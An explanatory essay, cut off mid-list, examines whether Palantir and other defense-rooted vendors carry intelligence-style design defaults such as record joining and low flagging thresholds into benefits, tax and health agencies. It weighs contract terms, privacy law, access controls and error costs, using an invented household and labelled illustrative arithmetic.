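# Defense and Intelligence Software Vendors in Civilian Government: Do Their Design Defaults Carry Over?

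## The firms, the agencies and the terms used here

A defense-rooted vendor is a software company that built its products mainly for military or intelligence customers and earned most of its early revenue from them. Several such companies now also supply tax authorities, health services, benefits offices and immigration agencies. The best known is Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells software for joining and searching large sets of records.

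Every product has design defaults, which are the things it does, or makes easy, unless the customer changes it. A tool for finding insurgents makes it easy to join records about people, trace who knows whom and rank suspects. Critics and defenders of these contracts disagree about whether those defaults remain when a benefits office adopts the product, and whether anyone there writes down what the system must and must not do.

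### Palantir and its products

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and three others founded Palantir in 2003. In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the Central Intelligence Agency, provided seed money, according to SecurityWeek. Palantir writes in its *Registration Statement on Form S-1*, which it filed in 2020 to sell shares to the public, that it began with software for American intelligence agencies working on counterterrorism and took on commercial customers later.

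Palantir's first product, Gotham, was for analysts who were "hunting for needles not in one, but in thousands of haystacks." Soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq had been mapping networks of insurgents and bomb makers by hand. Gotham let analysts search intercepted signals and informants' reports together and look for patterns across them. Palantir then decided that companies had similar trouble with their data and built Foundry for them, a general system for cleaning, joining and analyzing records. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, also lists two more products. Apollo installs and updates the others. AIP, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, dates from 2023 and connects large language models from outside suppliers to a customer's data and procedures.

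Foundry and Gotham overlap in who buys them, so the product's name is a poor guide to what an agency does with it. Nicole Bennett, who studies government data, comes close to dividing them into an office product and a spy product in Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025), where Foundry serves corporations and Gotham mostly serves governments. But many of Palantir's government customers use Foundry, as do all of its commercial ones. American tax investigators have both products. The English health service took Foundry for its pandemic work, while the US health department bought Gotham for the same emergency.

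Palantir had 125 customers in the first half of 2020 and 954 at the end of 2025. Its revenue rose from $742.6 million in 2019 to $4.5 billion in 2025, 54 percent of it from governments. Gerut (2026), in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, reports third-quarter sales of $2.3 billion and a company forecast of about $8.53 billion for the whole of 2026. In that quarter, American companies ($984 million) outspent the American government ($953 million) for the first time. Although the government no longer provides most of its American revenue, Palantir still counts as defense-rooted because of where its products came from.

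### Other suppliers with the same roots

Palantir gets most of the attention, but it is not the first or only defense vendor to move into civilian government. Northrop Grumman, the maker of the B-2 bomber, built the Fraud Prevention System that Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, has used to screen claims since 2011. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, bought the data-analysis firm Detica in 2008. Detica helped build Connect, the system the UK tax authority uses to pick people for investigation.

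Amentum, an engineering contractor whose forerunners include the military services firm DynCorp, fits this group less closely. It holds a $282.5 million contract to install biometric systems at 130 centers that handle applications for US immigration benefits, according to Biometric Update's *Amentum wins $282M contract for US biometric immigration systems*. Amentum mostly supplies staff, equipment and integration work, so a claim about inherited design applies much better to Palantir or Detica, which sell products with a history.

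### How Palantir reached civilian offices

The main entries, in order:

- September 2018: the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, sign a purchase agreement for a tool called Lead and Case Analytics after three bids, according to the contract database HigherGov.
- March 2020: the National Health Service (NHS) in England adopts Foundry for its Covid-19 data store, which officials announced in the blog post *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020).
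- April 2020: the US health department makes two awards, worth $24.9 million together, for its pandemic platform HHS Protect, as FedScoop reported.
- November 2020: the US Food and Drug Administration orders a data and analytics platform for $48.2 million, with one bid on HigherGov's record.
- November 2023: a consortium under Palantir wins the NHS Federated Data Platform, which NHS England's *Procurement* page values at £330 million over seven years.
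- October 2025: US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for visas, work permits and citizenship, starts a contract of under $100,000 for a platform to vet marriages, according to Mathews (2025), in *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform*.
- April 2026: the US Department of Agriculture signs a $300 million purchase agreement, the subject of a column in AgriNews' *What is Palantir and why is USDA giving it $300 million?* (2026).

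The dates mark Palantir's large or documented entries into agencies, some of which had dealt with the company earlier. By 2010 the board that policed federal stimulus spending was using Palantir to look for fraud. FindLaw dates the first IRS contracts to 2014 and puts their total at about $200 million. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has been a customer since at least 2011, but it is a police agency that arrests and deports people, so its purchases are weak evidence of how the software moves into offices that hand out benefits.

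Two of these contracts began in emergencies. The US health department cited "unusual and compelling urgency" to justify a sole-source award, a contract given to one supplier without competition. The Office of Senator Warren (2020) confirmed the sum from federal spending records and asked what protected the data. In England, *The power of data in a pandemic* promised to close the data store once the outbreak was over. NHS England instead published a 12-month transition contract in June 2023 and chose a supplier for the permanent platform that November. The award notice on Contracts Finder (2023) gives a value of £182.2 million and an end date of 15 February 2027, so a decision on that contract is due soon.

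Other purchases went through ordinary channels. The IRS and Food and Drug Administration orders both used the same Federal Supply Schedule contract, a sort of catalogue with terms agreed in advance, and HigherGov records both as purchases of a commercial item. Contracts also commonly start small. The first marriage-vetting contract paid for "Phase 0", and Federal Compass' *US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) Awarded Task Orders and BPA Calls* already lists a Phase 1 order after it. Palantir says its method is to take on a customer's most pressing problem first, earn trust, and then extend the software to more users and divisions.

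Agencies usually start by using this software to look for fraud. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration, which lends to small American firms, widened its use of Palantir in July 2026 to check pandemic loans for fraud. By then the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over some $10 billion in suspected fraud. Some of them presumably did nothing wrong, and describing such cases requires more technical terms.

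### One household, three records

In an invented example, Maria Reyes lives at 14 Elm Street with two children. The tax agency has her return, which lists her Social Security number, address and wages. A clinic has her date of birth, phone number and emergency contact, Daniel Ortiz, whom a receptionist entered as "partner, same address". The benefits office has her application for food assistance, which lists three people and one income. Daniel files his own tax return from 14 Elm Street and earns much more than Maria.

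Data fusion means joining records from separate sources so that an official can search them as one record of a person or event. Here the tax return and the benefits application are easy to join because they share a Social Security number. The clinic file doesn't have one, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and phone numbers and estimate how likely it is that the two Marias are the same woman. Someone has to choose the cut-off above which the software treats them as a match. If the cut-off is low, the clinic file of a different Maria Reyes may be added to the record.

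The next layer, called an ontology, maps raw tables to objects, such as a person, an address or a payment, and to the links between them. Maria becomes one object and 14 Elm Street another, with a "lives at" link between them. An official who clicks on the address now sees Daniel, whom the benefits office had no record of. Palantir's version does more than map data. The company writes that its Ontology combines "the data, logic, and actions" behind a decision. The same object can therefore hold data, a rule (for instance, flag any benefits household with an adult earner whom the application leaves out) and a button that opens an inquiry or holds a payment.

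Decision support is software that ranks, flags or recommends while an official formally decides. The rule flags Maria and places her 40th on a list of 3,000. A caseworker with twenty files to clear that afternoon opens her file and sees a record of an undeclared partner with a salary.

But Daniel moved out in February. His tax return had his old address, and the clinic never asked Maria to update her emergency contact. Each record was accurate when it was made, and the mistake came from combining them. The caseworker can discover this with one phone call, or can stop the payment and wait for Maria to ring. Palantir says that decisions affecting people's rights "cannot be left solely to computers", and here the caseworker, not a computer, makes the decision.

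The IRS tool joins records on a far larger scale. The agency's criminal investigators use it to find connections between "disparate sets of data", according to a privacy impact assessment (IRS, 2024), a document that US agencies must publish for many systems to explain what personal data the system uses and why. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026) draws on contract papers obtained by the watchdog group American Oversight. The papers list tax returns, bank statements, data from the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 health insurance law) and everything available from the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, along with calls, texts and emails between people under investigation. They also describe finding "the needle in the hay stack", which is almost the same phrase Palantir uses for intelligence work. Similar sales language is weak evidence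 that the designs are similar, and tax investigators are much closer to intelligence analysts than Maria's caseworker is.

The same software can also keep records apart. Palantir lists purpose-based access control as a feature. It checks the user's role and also grants access to data only for a stated and approved purpose. With that control on, the caseworker would not see the clinic file. It matters a lot whether the control is on when the software arrives, whether the agency has to ask for it, and who may turn it off, but these details aren't in a feature list.

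### Value specification and the eight-part test

Value specification means stating openly which goals a system serves, how it weighs one kind of error against another, and what it may never do. In the Reyes story, somebody chose the cut-off for matching and decided, perhaps without noticing, that missing an overpayment was worse than leaving a frightened family without money for food. When nobody states these choices, the engineer who configured the software makes them, or the software's default applies.

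A contract is the obvious place to state them. Most contract terms concern price, uptime and security, and a system can meet every one of those while flagging the wrong people all day. An alignment-relevant constraint is a term that binds the system's goals, limits, oversight or correction. (AI researchers use "alignment" for the fit between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend.) Eight such constraints make up the test:

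1. Permitted purposes. The contract should name the uses it allows. "Checking eligibility for food assistance" is a limit; "improving program integrity" hardly is.
2. Limits on combining data. This covers which sources the agency may join to which, and whose approval a new join needs. The clinic file is the item to watch.
3. Error targets. How many wrong flags are acceptable for each right one, who measures them, and what happens when the system misses the target?
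4. Human decision and appeal. Somebody must look at the case before a payment stops, and must have the time and the duty to check it. Maria must learn of the flag and have a way to contest it.
5. Logging and audit. The system should keep a record of who searched for whom and why, and somebody outside the team that runs it should have the right to read that record.
6. Limits on training and reuse. The question is whether the supplier may use Maria's records, or the caseworkers' corrections, to train models or to improve what it sells to others.
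7. Control of changes. The agency should approve new rules, new data sources and new model versions. Palantir's engineers could already manage more than 41,000 software upgrades a week across customers' installations in 2020, so a system that an agency tested in spring may be a different one by autumn.
8. Power to stop and leave. The agency should be able to switch off a function at once, and to end the contract with its data, its rules and its object map in usable form. Without that it faces lock-in, a dependence that makes leaving costly or slow.

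A contract term passes the test if an outsider could read it, check the system's logs and tell whether anyone had broken it. A promise to act responsibly does not pass. The test's weakness is that it misses limits set outside the contract. A contract may omit any limit on combining data because a statute already forbids it and the agency saw no reason to repeat the statute.

### The laws on records

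The general law in the United States is the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers files that federal agencies look up by a person's name or number. An agency may not disclose such a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The broadest exception, the "routine use", lets an agency share a record for a purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record, if it first publishes the use in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and takes comments for thirty days. The agency writes the notice itself, so the amount of sharing allowed depends heavily on how broadly it words the notice. Within an agency, employees whose duties require a record can see it without a routine use. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. A 1988 amendment would help Maria if the flag came from a match against a federal file. Under it, agencies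 that match files to check benefits generally need a written agreement, and must verify a hit and notify the person before they reduce a payment.

Tax records have a stricter rule, section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code. Returns, and nearly everything the IRS learns in handling them, are confidential, and officials may disclose them only where the section allows it. Congress put the rule in roughly its present form in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax files against its enemies. Widening the exceptions takes an act of Congress, not just an agency notice. The existing exceptions are long and specific. One lets benefits offices receive certain income data to check eligibility, so part of the join in Maria's case could be lawful. Another permits some disclosures for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. Contractors who work on tax administration may see returns, and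 they face the same criminal penalties as IRS staff for leaking them.

Under UK law, the controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor is the supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its documented instructions. A written contract must bind the processor, and a processor that begins to set its own purposes legally becomes a controller, with a controller's duties. The officials who announced the Covid-19 store relied on this distinction, calling Palantir "a data processor, not a data controller" that could not use the data more widely without NHS England's permission. NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* page also lists the company under a data processing contract. Under the UK's purpose limitation rule, data gathered for one use may not be used for an incompatible one without new authority. The controller and processor roles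 determine who is responsible for the purposes, but they settle much less about the product, because the regulator's guidance lets a processor choose many technical means. A matching cut-off or the layout of a case screen can look like a technical matter even when it affects someone like Maria.

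## The view that defense and intelligence defaults carry over

Critics object to Palantir's civilian contracts for many reasons, including the company's politics, its lobbying and its work for armies. A separate argument, about defaults, concerns what happens when a benefits office or a hospital adopts software whose makers began by helping intelligence agencies look for terrorists. That argument would need an answer whatever the company's politics.

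Most of the people who make the argument are campaigners and lawyers. Chioma Chukwu, who directs American Oversight, told The Intercept that Palantir's business model "is premised on integrating data and expanding surveillance capabilities." Good Law Project's *Palantir puts surveillance at the heart of the NHS* comes from a British group that challenges government contracts in court, and warns of "a culture of state surveillance" in the health service. A few scholars have supplied evidence, chiefly Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studied the Los Angeles police, and Andrew Iliadis and Amelia Acker, who studied Palantir's patents. Put together, their case runs roughly like this:

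1. The civilian product shares code and concepts with the intelligence product.
2. Its defaults favor joining records, mapping relationships and producing leads.
3. Busy agencies keep the defaults they receive.
4. So civilian work drifts toward suspicion, and officials come to treat claimants, patients and taxpayers as possible suspects.

There is decent evidence about shared code and about what the software makes easy. But the conclusion depends on what agencies do with their settings, and there is little evidence about that.

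### Shared code and concepts

Palantir built Foundry for companies, but some critics overstate its link to intelligence work. A speaker in Good Law Project's *The Shadow Contract Episode 3 Transcript* (2026) describes both Gotham and Foundry as "originally developed for counterterrorism and intelligence analysis". The argument that defaults carry over can rest on a weaker link between the two products, which Palantir has acknowledged. At a 2025 hearing of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the MP Kit Malthouse asked Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, about dragging and dropping data between health and military systems. Mosley answered that armies use Foundry alongside Gotham, which is why "moving data and other applications between the two is seamless." He added that a decision to do it would be very grave. The exchange appears in *Concerns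 Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026), a briefing for hospital boards by Medact, a charity of health workers.

*The seer and the seen* (Iliadis and Acker, 2022) examined the concepts in Palantir's patent filings rather than its code. It covered the 155 filings on Google Patents, as of August 2020, that contained the word "ontology", more than 5,000 pages in all. An algorithm grouped words that tend to occur together, and the researchers named the 20 resulting groups. Most concern data handling, such as linking objects or drawing maps, but one is about medical fraud claims, another is about financial fraud, and a third mixes fraud with hacking and attacks. So Palantir's engineers were describing health fraud and security threats with the same basic vocabulary.

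The study sampled only patent filings that use the word "ontology", so it can't show how much of Palantir's work relies on the idea. Patent offices had granted only 51 of the 155 filings. Iliadis and Acker concede that a patent may not match what a company can do, though they judge these filings to be a close approximation.

Shared concepts are also weak evidence that civilian software has inherited the purposes of defense and intelligence software. Iliadis and Acker themselves trace ontologies to information science and the early web, and note that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook organize their data in related ways. Mapping objects and the links between them does not by itself make an office work like an intelligence agency, since many online shops do the same.

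As for the seamless transfer of records, Palantir (2026) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, in a letter that each customer's copy of the software is "legally, technically, and operationally distinct." Shared code makes it easier to move records from a health service to an army, but someone in government would still have to order the transfer.

### What the software makes easy

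The object-and-link model is the most important way that defaults carry over from one customer to the next. In an ordinary table of claims, someone viewing Maria Reyes's row would need a reason to look for her housemate, Daniel Ortiz, and would probably have to send a request to another office. When the records are linked, his appears on the screen unless somebody has hidden it, even if nobody has decided that a claimant's housemates are relevant.

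Iliadis and Acker reproduce a patent picture of such a screen. It shows six people in an investigation, with links between them labeled as payments, phone calls, "Same Address" and "Same Flight", among others. The flight label suggests that the engineers had security investigators in mind, but the address label would also suit a benefits office.

Search across sources is another way the defaults carry over, because it lets an official start from a person instead of a claim. In 2019 the news site Motherboard obtained a Gotham manual for police. According to Schneier on Security's *Palantir's Surveillance Service for Law Enforcement* (2019), an officer with a name tied to a license plate could use plate-reader data to find where and when that person had driven. A name could also lead to email addresses, phone numbers, past homes and bank accounts. Benefits offices ordinarily start with an application,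 which an official then checks.

Palantir says it is not building a "master database" of Americans. EFF replies that it never alleged a single database. It worries that officers can query many databases through one interface, which from their side "can be a distinction without a difference." EFF seems right as far as the person whose records are searched is concerned. A patient is no better off if the software looked up her clinic file on demand than if it had copied the file. But the distinction does affect which records officers can search, because a search reaches only the sources that somebody has connected, and connecting another department's files takes an agreement.

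In one health care filing, the engineers describe a lead as a "healthcare fraud attack alert" with a risk level and a field for the source. "Attack" is a common term in network security but an odd one for a false pharmacy claim, so its use here is a small piece of evidence that the engineers brought ideas with them. A clerk may never see the word, however.

Hospitals are the best counterexample. English hospital trusts use Foundry to fill operating theatres and manage waiting lists, and staff can rank surgical patients by urgency without treating anyone as a suspect. In answers that Medact (2026) published, Palantir credits the platform with 100,000 additional operations. Medact replied that it could find no public data or method behind the figure. Even if the figure is too high, hospital staff do use the software this way, so the object-and-link model can serve a purpose that doesn't involve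 suspects.

Restraints can carry over as well. Palantir told Medact that security organizations had helped it hone its technology for more than two decades, and offered this as a reason to trust it. Agencies that handle secrets have to control who sees what, and Palantir says its platforms log every interaction in a record that users cannot erase. The point is fair, but an intelligence agency divides up its files mainly to keep secrets from people without clearance. Maria's trouble comes from a caseworker who is authorized to open her file, so an access check doesn't help her. EFF adds that logs protect people only if somebody uses them to detect harm and then makes changes.

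### Engineers inside the agency, and secrecy

Palantir also places what it calls "forward deployed software engineers" with its customers. Iliadis and Acker describe how these engineers join up the data and build custom tools. An engineer who has spent three years on a fraud project knows which screens the investigators liked and will presumably build something similar for the next customer. Nicole Bennett argues in Techdirt that the supplier ends up helping to define "how targets are prioritized" and how officials justify their decisions.

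Palantir replies that its engineers see NHS data only under the direction of the NHS bodies that control it, and only for engineering tasks such as installing data pipelines. This doesn't address the engineers' influence over design, which they can have without reading patient files. On a larger scale, according to Medact, Palantir's Mosley argued in January 2025 that Britain should adopt a "common operating system" linking data from the NHS, the welfare department and other public bodies, and gave Foundry as an example.

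In *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Feng and Stanley (2026) offer a test of how much blame a supplier deserves. They write that nobody would blame Microsoft if border officers used an Excel spreadsheet in an abusive operation. They consider a supplier more culpable if it drives the demand for a tool, builds it specially, is one of the few that could have built it, or tailors it to an abusive policy. They admit that they don't know the full answers for Palantir.

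The test is sensible, but it fits poorly with the argument about defaults. The more closely Palantir fits a tool to what immigration officers ask for, the less the tool reflects habits from Afghanistan. A single system can have both inherited and custom features, but critics can't count the same feature both as specified by the customer and as carried over with the software.

Outsiders could settle some of this if they were allowed to read the software's settings. American Oversight sued in April 2026 because five federal bodies, including the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration, had produced no records in response to its requests about Palantir tools. Privacy International's *All roads lead to Palantir*, a joint project with the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants, reports that only four of 11 information requests about the company's British public contracts were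 answered. *The NHS’s multi-million pound deal with Palantir*, by the legal campaign group Foxglove, says that Foxglove and the news site openDemocracy had to force the government to publish the Covid data store contract.

Critics tend to treat the secrecy as an intelligence habit that came with the supplier. They may be right, but government bodies failed to answer these requests, and agencies are slow to answer requests of all kinds. To show that the secrecy came from Palantir, someone would have to compare the answers about its contracts with the answers about, say, a payroll company's, and none of these groups reports such a comparison. Palantir cites commercial confidentiality for what it left out of its letter to EFF, a reason a payroll company might also give.

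### Do agencies keep the defaults?

The argument depends on agencies leaving the default settings alone, and critics defend this assumption mostly by appealing to common sense. They reason that a caseworker with twenty files to clear won't rewrite the matching rules, and that an office with no engineers of its own will rely on the supplier's.

Brayne (2017), in *Big Data Surveillance*, discusses why organizations adopt these tools, and her discussion suggests a further reason that defaults carry over. One theory in sociology is that organizations adopt the tools because others have and because doing so makes them look legitimate, with or without evidence that the tools work. An office that bought its software to look modern has little motive to change its defaults.

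The documented cases fit this view badly. EFF cites a leaked user guide for ELITE, a tool Palantir supplies to immigration officers for finding people's likely addresses. The guide includes an instruction to disable the filters and "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset." Officers were thus taught to override a default rather than keep it, which is worse for anyone worried about software that treats people as suspects. This is only one guide, and immigration officers are not benefits clerks, but it suggests that the premise needs rewording. Who can change a setting, and which way their managers push them, may matter more than the default.

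Some English hospitals instead stopped using Palantir's tools, so they neither kept nor changed the defaults. Of the 36 that tried the tools before the national contract, 11 had suspended or paused their pilots by March 2023, according to Foxglove. Milton Keynes dropped its pilot after staff had to enter data by hand.

### An illustrative example: the cost of a wrong flag

The default that could do the most damage if left unchanged is probably the cut-off score above which the software flags a case.

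A benefits office receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its tool catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 998,000 honest ones. It therefore flags 1,800 fraudulent claims and 19,960 honest ones, so about 8 percent of its 21,760 flags are correct (this share is the tool's precision).

Whether that is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent. Let c_fp be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and c_fn the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). If the office flags the claim, it makes an error only when the claim is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_fp. If it leaves the claim alone, it makes an error only when the claim is fraudulent, and the expected cost is p × c_fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

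p × c_fn > (1 − p) × c_fp,

which rearranges to

p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn).

The right-hand side is the cost-minimizing threshold. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01, so the office should flag any claim with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, so the office should flag only claims that are more likely fraudulent than not.

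The table compares using the invented tool, exactly as described, with having no tool. One false alarm counts as one unit of loss.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cost-minimizing threshold | Total cost with the tool | Total cost with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 39,760 | 198,000 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 21,760 | 18,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20,160 | 2,000 |

The tool does more good than harm only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. An analyst looking for a bomb plot would readily accept that condition, since a false alarm may waste an afternoon and a miss may lead to deaths. In a benefits office, however, a missed fraud might cost a few hundred dollars, while a false alarm might deprive a family of a month's food. If engineers kept the analyst's cut-off for the benefits office and nobody changed it, the office could easily do more harm with the tool than without it. The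 harm is ten times greater in the bottom row.

This arithmetic is not evidence about the accuracy of a real product or about the cut-off that Palantir or any other vendor supplies. Low precision doesn't point to a military background either, because it comes mostly from fraud being rare, and a tool from a vendor with no military customers would have the same problem. The formula also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that about one in ten claims with a score of 0.1 is fraudulent. An agency would have to check that against its own cases.

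The harm a false alarm does also depends on the agency rather than the software, because the agency decides what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a phone call, a false alarm does little harm and a low cut-off makes sense, but if a flag stops the payment, a false alarm does a lot of harm. An agency that considers only the harm to itself will choose a low cut-off even without inheriting one, because claimants bear the rest.

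### From services to suspects

Most of the evidence that organizations drift toward suspicion comes from policing. For her 2017 article, Brayne observed and interviewed members of the Los Angeles Police Department over two and a half years. She found that its databases had come to include people who had never had direct contact with the police, and that the department was merging in records that other institutions had collected for their own purposes. This unplanned reuse of data is called function creep. *Nightmarish Implements*, a New Rambler Review piece on Brayne's later book, credits a Palantir platform with making possible "dragnet" surveillance, which collects information on everyone, not only suspects.

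Brayne offers her findings as a model for other institutions, and the part about merged records does look transferable. But she studied a police force that used a growing suite of systems and was suspicious of people before Palantir arrived, and she found that in some respects the new tools only amplified what officers already did. Her research is also getting old, since it ended in 2018, according to a review on Jotwell.

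New Orleans is closer to a real test because the customer was the mayor's office. Palantir describes its work for the city as a philanthropic project to support services that would reduce murders. Iliadis and Acker summarize an account by the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, in which the software identified roughly 3,000 people who were likely to die by homicide. The fire department then adjusted its presence around schools and the health department concentrated on high-risk schools, both of which were welfare uses of the combined data.

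Other accounts of the same project are more critical. Feng and Stanley write that the American Civil Liberties Union objected in 2018 to a risk database with "threat scores". Medact, citing an investigation by the news site The Verge, writes that the software predicted who would commit violence as well as who would suffer it. Members of the city council had not known about the program, and the city ended it after The Verge's story. Palantir denies that this was predictive policing, which it defines as predicting "whether someone might commit a crime." If Medact's description is right, a civilian office set out to protect people and ended up scoring some of them as threats, which is roughly what the critics predict. It is much harder to tell whether the software caused this or whether a city worried about gang killings would have asked for it anyway.

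In England, the drift is still a prediction. In openDemocracy's *Palantir is turning the NHS into a tool for mass surveillance*, Duncan McCann of Good Law Project compared the health platform to the American systems that build profiles for immigration raids and said that "the exact same thing is being enabled" in Britain. Palantir told Medact that separate organizations on the platform do not share data. Medact does not claim that they do, but it fears what a later government might order.

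That fear is reasonable, but the danger doesn't depend much on Palantir. In 2017 Kingsley Manning, a former head of NHS Digital, revealed that the Home Office, which runs immigration control, had repeatedly demanded migrants' confidential health data without a proper legal framework. Palantir had no NHS contract then. Tom Bartlett, a technologist who worked on the new platform and has publicly defended it, told openDemocracy that "you could pull Palantir out" and the danger would remain, since a government might still want to connect health records to the Home Office's. EFF sees much the same danger when a government pools records it collected to provide services and uses them for something unrelated.

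This evidence suggests that most of the risk comes from joining records, and that the supplier's history adds to it mainly by making the joining quick and familiar. Foxglove raised a similar concern in 2023 when it asked what would prevent new uses of patients' data once the platform was running. The main safeguard it could identify was the health secretary and the officials at NHS England.

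## The view that the customer sets the values

Foxglove complained that patients depend mainly on the health secretary and NHS England's officials. Palantir and its customers think this is how it should be, because officials answer to ministers and ministers answer to Parliament, while a software company is unelected. On this view, the agency decides which records go into the system, who may look at them and why, and a citizen who dislikes the result should raise it with the agency.

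### What the supplier and its customers say

Palantir calls itself a data processor in its privacy statement and writes that "it is our customers, and not Palantir, who are in control" of what data they process and how. In its description of Foundry for G-Cloud, the British government's catalogue of cloud services, Palantir (2024) says that the customer can name the users who may discover, read, modify or delete each dataset. Former employees told WIRED, in *What Does Palantir Actually Do?*, that people mistake the company for a data broker or a data miner.

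NHS England gives much the same account in its *Contract explainer*, writing that Palantir handles data only as an NHS user directs and that each hospital trust controls who gets into its own copy of the platform. In *NHS Federated Data Platform* (2025), Gloucestershire Hospitals tells the public that it is "for us" and other local bodies to decide how to use the platform and who can access what. The page still contains the placeholder "(insert trust/ICB name)" just above that statement, so the trust evidently copied the statement from a template.

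A trust also has less freedom than the template suggests, because it shares the role of customer with NHS England and has the smaller say. Under the information governance framework, which NHS England publishes as *Federated Data Platform*, NHS England sets the parameters. Within them, the trust chooses whether to take part, which products to use and which data to put in. The choice of whether to take part is shrinking, because NHS England notes in its *Frequently asked questions* that, under planning guidance, every provider is now expected to join by 2028/29.

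Palantir defends this division of labor on democratic grounds. In a July 2025 letter, which appears in Amnesty International's *Palantir* (2025), the company wrote that government contractors "should not be in a position to set policy" and that it is not "an oversight authority" over the executive branch. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, made a similar point in a letter accompanying the 2020 share listing, quoted in Quartz's *The aftermath of Palantir's culture war IPO*. He objected to leaving moral questions to Silicon Valley's engineers, who he said know no more than others about "how society should be organized or what justice requires."

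This is a serious argument. If Palantir's engineers thought Maria Reyes's benefits office was too harsh and quietly raised the score at which the software flags a claim, some people would welcome the result. But they couldn't vote the engineers out, and the next team might lower the score again.

### Harm from scattered records

Palantir's *Privacy and Governance Whitepaper* (2024) describes organizations with a mix of old and new systems that struggle to get a reliable view of what happens to their own data. In an office like that, a caseworker who wants to know who lives at 14 Elm Street can phone a friend at the clinic, or get a spreadsheet from another department and leave it in a shared folder, where nobody will know who read it. Fraud can also go unnoticed, because a man who claims from two offices under two addresses looks honest to both. Joined records might even have helped Maria.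 If a housing office had noted in February that Daniel had moved out, her caseworker could have seen the note beside Daniel's out-of-date tax return.

NHS England gives more ordinary examples. One of its products brings together the information that health and social care teams need to discharge a patient, and another helps staff find duplicate entries on waiting lists.

These harms are plausible, but Palantir asserts them without measuring them. NHS England's quarterly benefit figures, which critics dispute, cover outcomes such as operations and long hospital stays, not lost records or improper access. The argument also justifies connecting only the files that a task requires. Having to write to another office for a file probably discouraged some prying.

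### What intelligence customers asked for

Palantir's claim that security customers taught it restraint has some logic. An agency whose analysts have different clearances is unlikely to pool its files until the software can show part of a record to one reader and hide that part from another. A benefits office that buys the same software may therefore get better protection than ordinary office software would give it. Palantir also claims a motive of its own, writing in its letter to EFF that it set out to protect the United States from terrorism without compromising privacy, and that it rejected the common belief that security required sacrificing privacy.

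Whatever weight that founding story deserves, the features exist, and the white paper lists them for Gotham, Foundry and AIP. Administrators can mark data as it arrives, down to a single table cell, and the marking carries over to anything staff make from that data. A "checkpoint" prompts users for a reason before an action such as exporting a file. Sensitive fields can stay masked until someone with permission unlocks them. Palantir (2022) reports that staff at one client unlock masked fields several thousand times a day and state a purpose each time. Probably no one reads all of those reasons, but having to give one may deter staff from looking out of curiosity.

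With ordinary office software, a caseworker who emails a spreadsheet loses control of it at once. Federal prosecutors in the United States have a Palantir system on which they share a link instead of a copy, and recipients see only the parts they have permission to see. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the USA Palantir Data Analytic Platform* (2025) states that the purpose of this design is to let staff share "the maximum amount of information" that their permissions allow. An agency that trusts its permissions will put more records in the system, so strict access controls and extensive linking of records tend to occur together.

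A vendor doesn't need a defense background to build such controls. Meta (2025), which makes its money from advertising, describes software that checks the purpose of a request for data against the purposes that the data's source allows, and marks the transfer as unsafe if they don't fit. NHS England bought a tool from the health-data company IQVIA to supplement Palantir's controls, although Palantir tells customers in a white paper that they need no separate provider of privacy technology. The tool registers each flow of data into and out of the platform and removes identifying details where the rules require it.

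Software can also include access controls without applying them by default. Palantir (2022) told the US government that its access controls and logs are "baked in", but a case that came to light in 2021 shows that data in its software can still be left unprotected. Four FBI employees could view restricted evidence from a prosecution they had nothing to do with for more than 15 months, because someone had loaded it into the bureau's Palantir system without restricting access. Satter (2021), in *FBI blooper allowed agents to use Palantir to see restricted material*, reports that Palantir's spokeswoman blamed the end user, who had not followed the FBI's protocols.

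The Daily Beast's *FBI Screwup Lets Agents Access Information They Weren't Supposed to See* quotes prosecutors telling the court that "the default setting is to permit access" for other FBI staff. The quote doesn't establish whether Palantir shipped the system that way or the FBI configured it. Either way, the default was open even though the customer was a security agency with every reason to insist on need-to-know rules. The case counts against the claim that protective defaults come with the software, although the tools for protection clearly do.

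### Purpose-based access control, step by step

The NHS framework sets out how purpose-based access control should work on top of the usual check on a user's role. The invented example here is a hospital that wants to free beds:

1. A manager proposes a purpose, which must fall under one of the broad uses that NHS England has approved for the whole platform. "Plan the discharge of patients who are well enough to leave" would probably qualify.
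2. If the hospital approves the purpose, it gets a closed space inside the hospital's own copy of the platform.
3. The hospital decides which data are necessary and proportionate for the purpose, and only those go into the space. The ward, the expected date of discharge and the arrangements for care at home go in. An old psychiatric file stays out unless someone makes a case for it.
4. A discharge coordinator with this task applies to join the space. She explains what level of permission she needs and why. She does not apply for particular records, because the hospital has already settled which ones the purpose requires.
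5. The platform records every request and approval.

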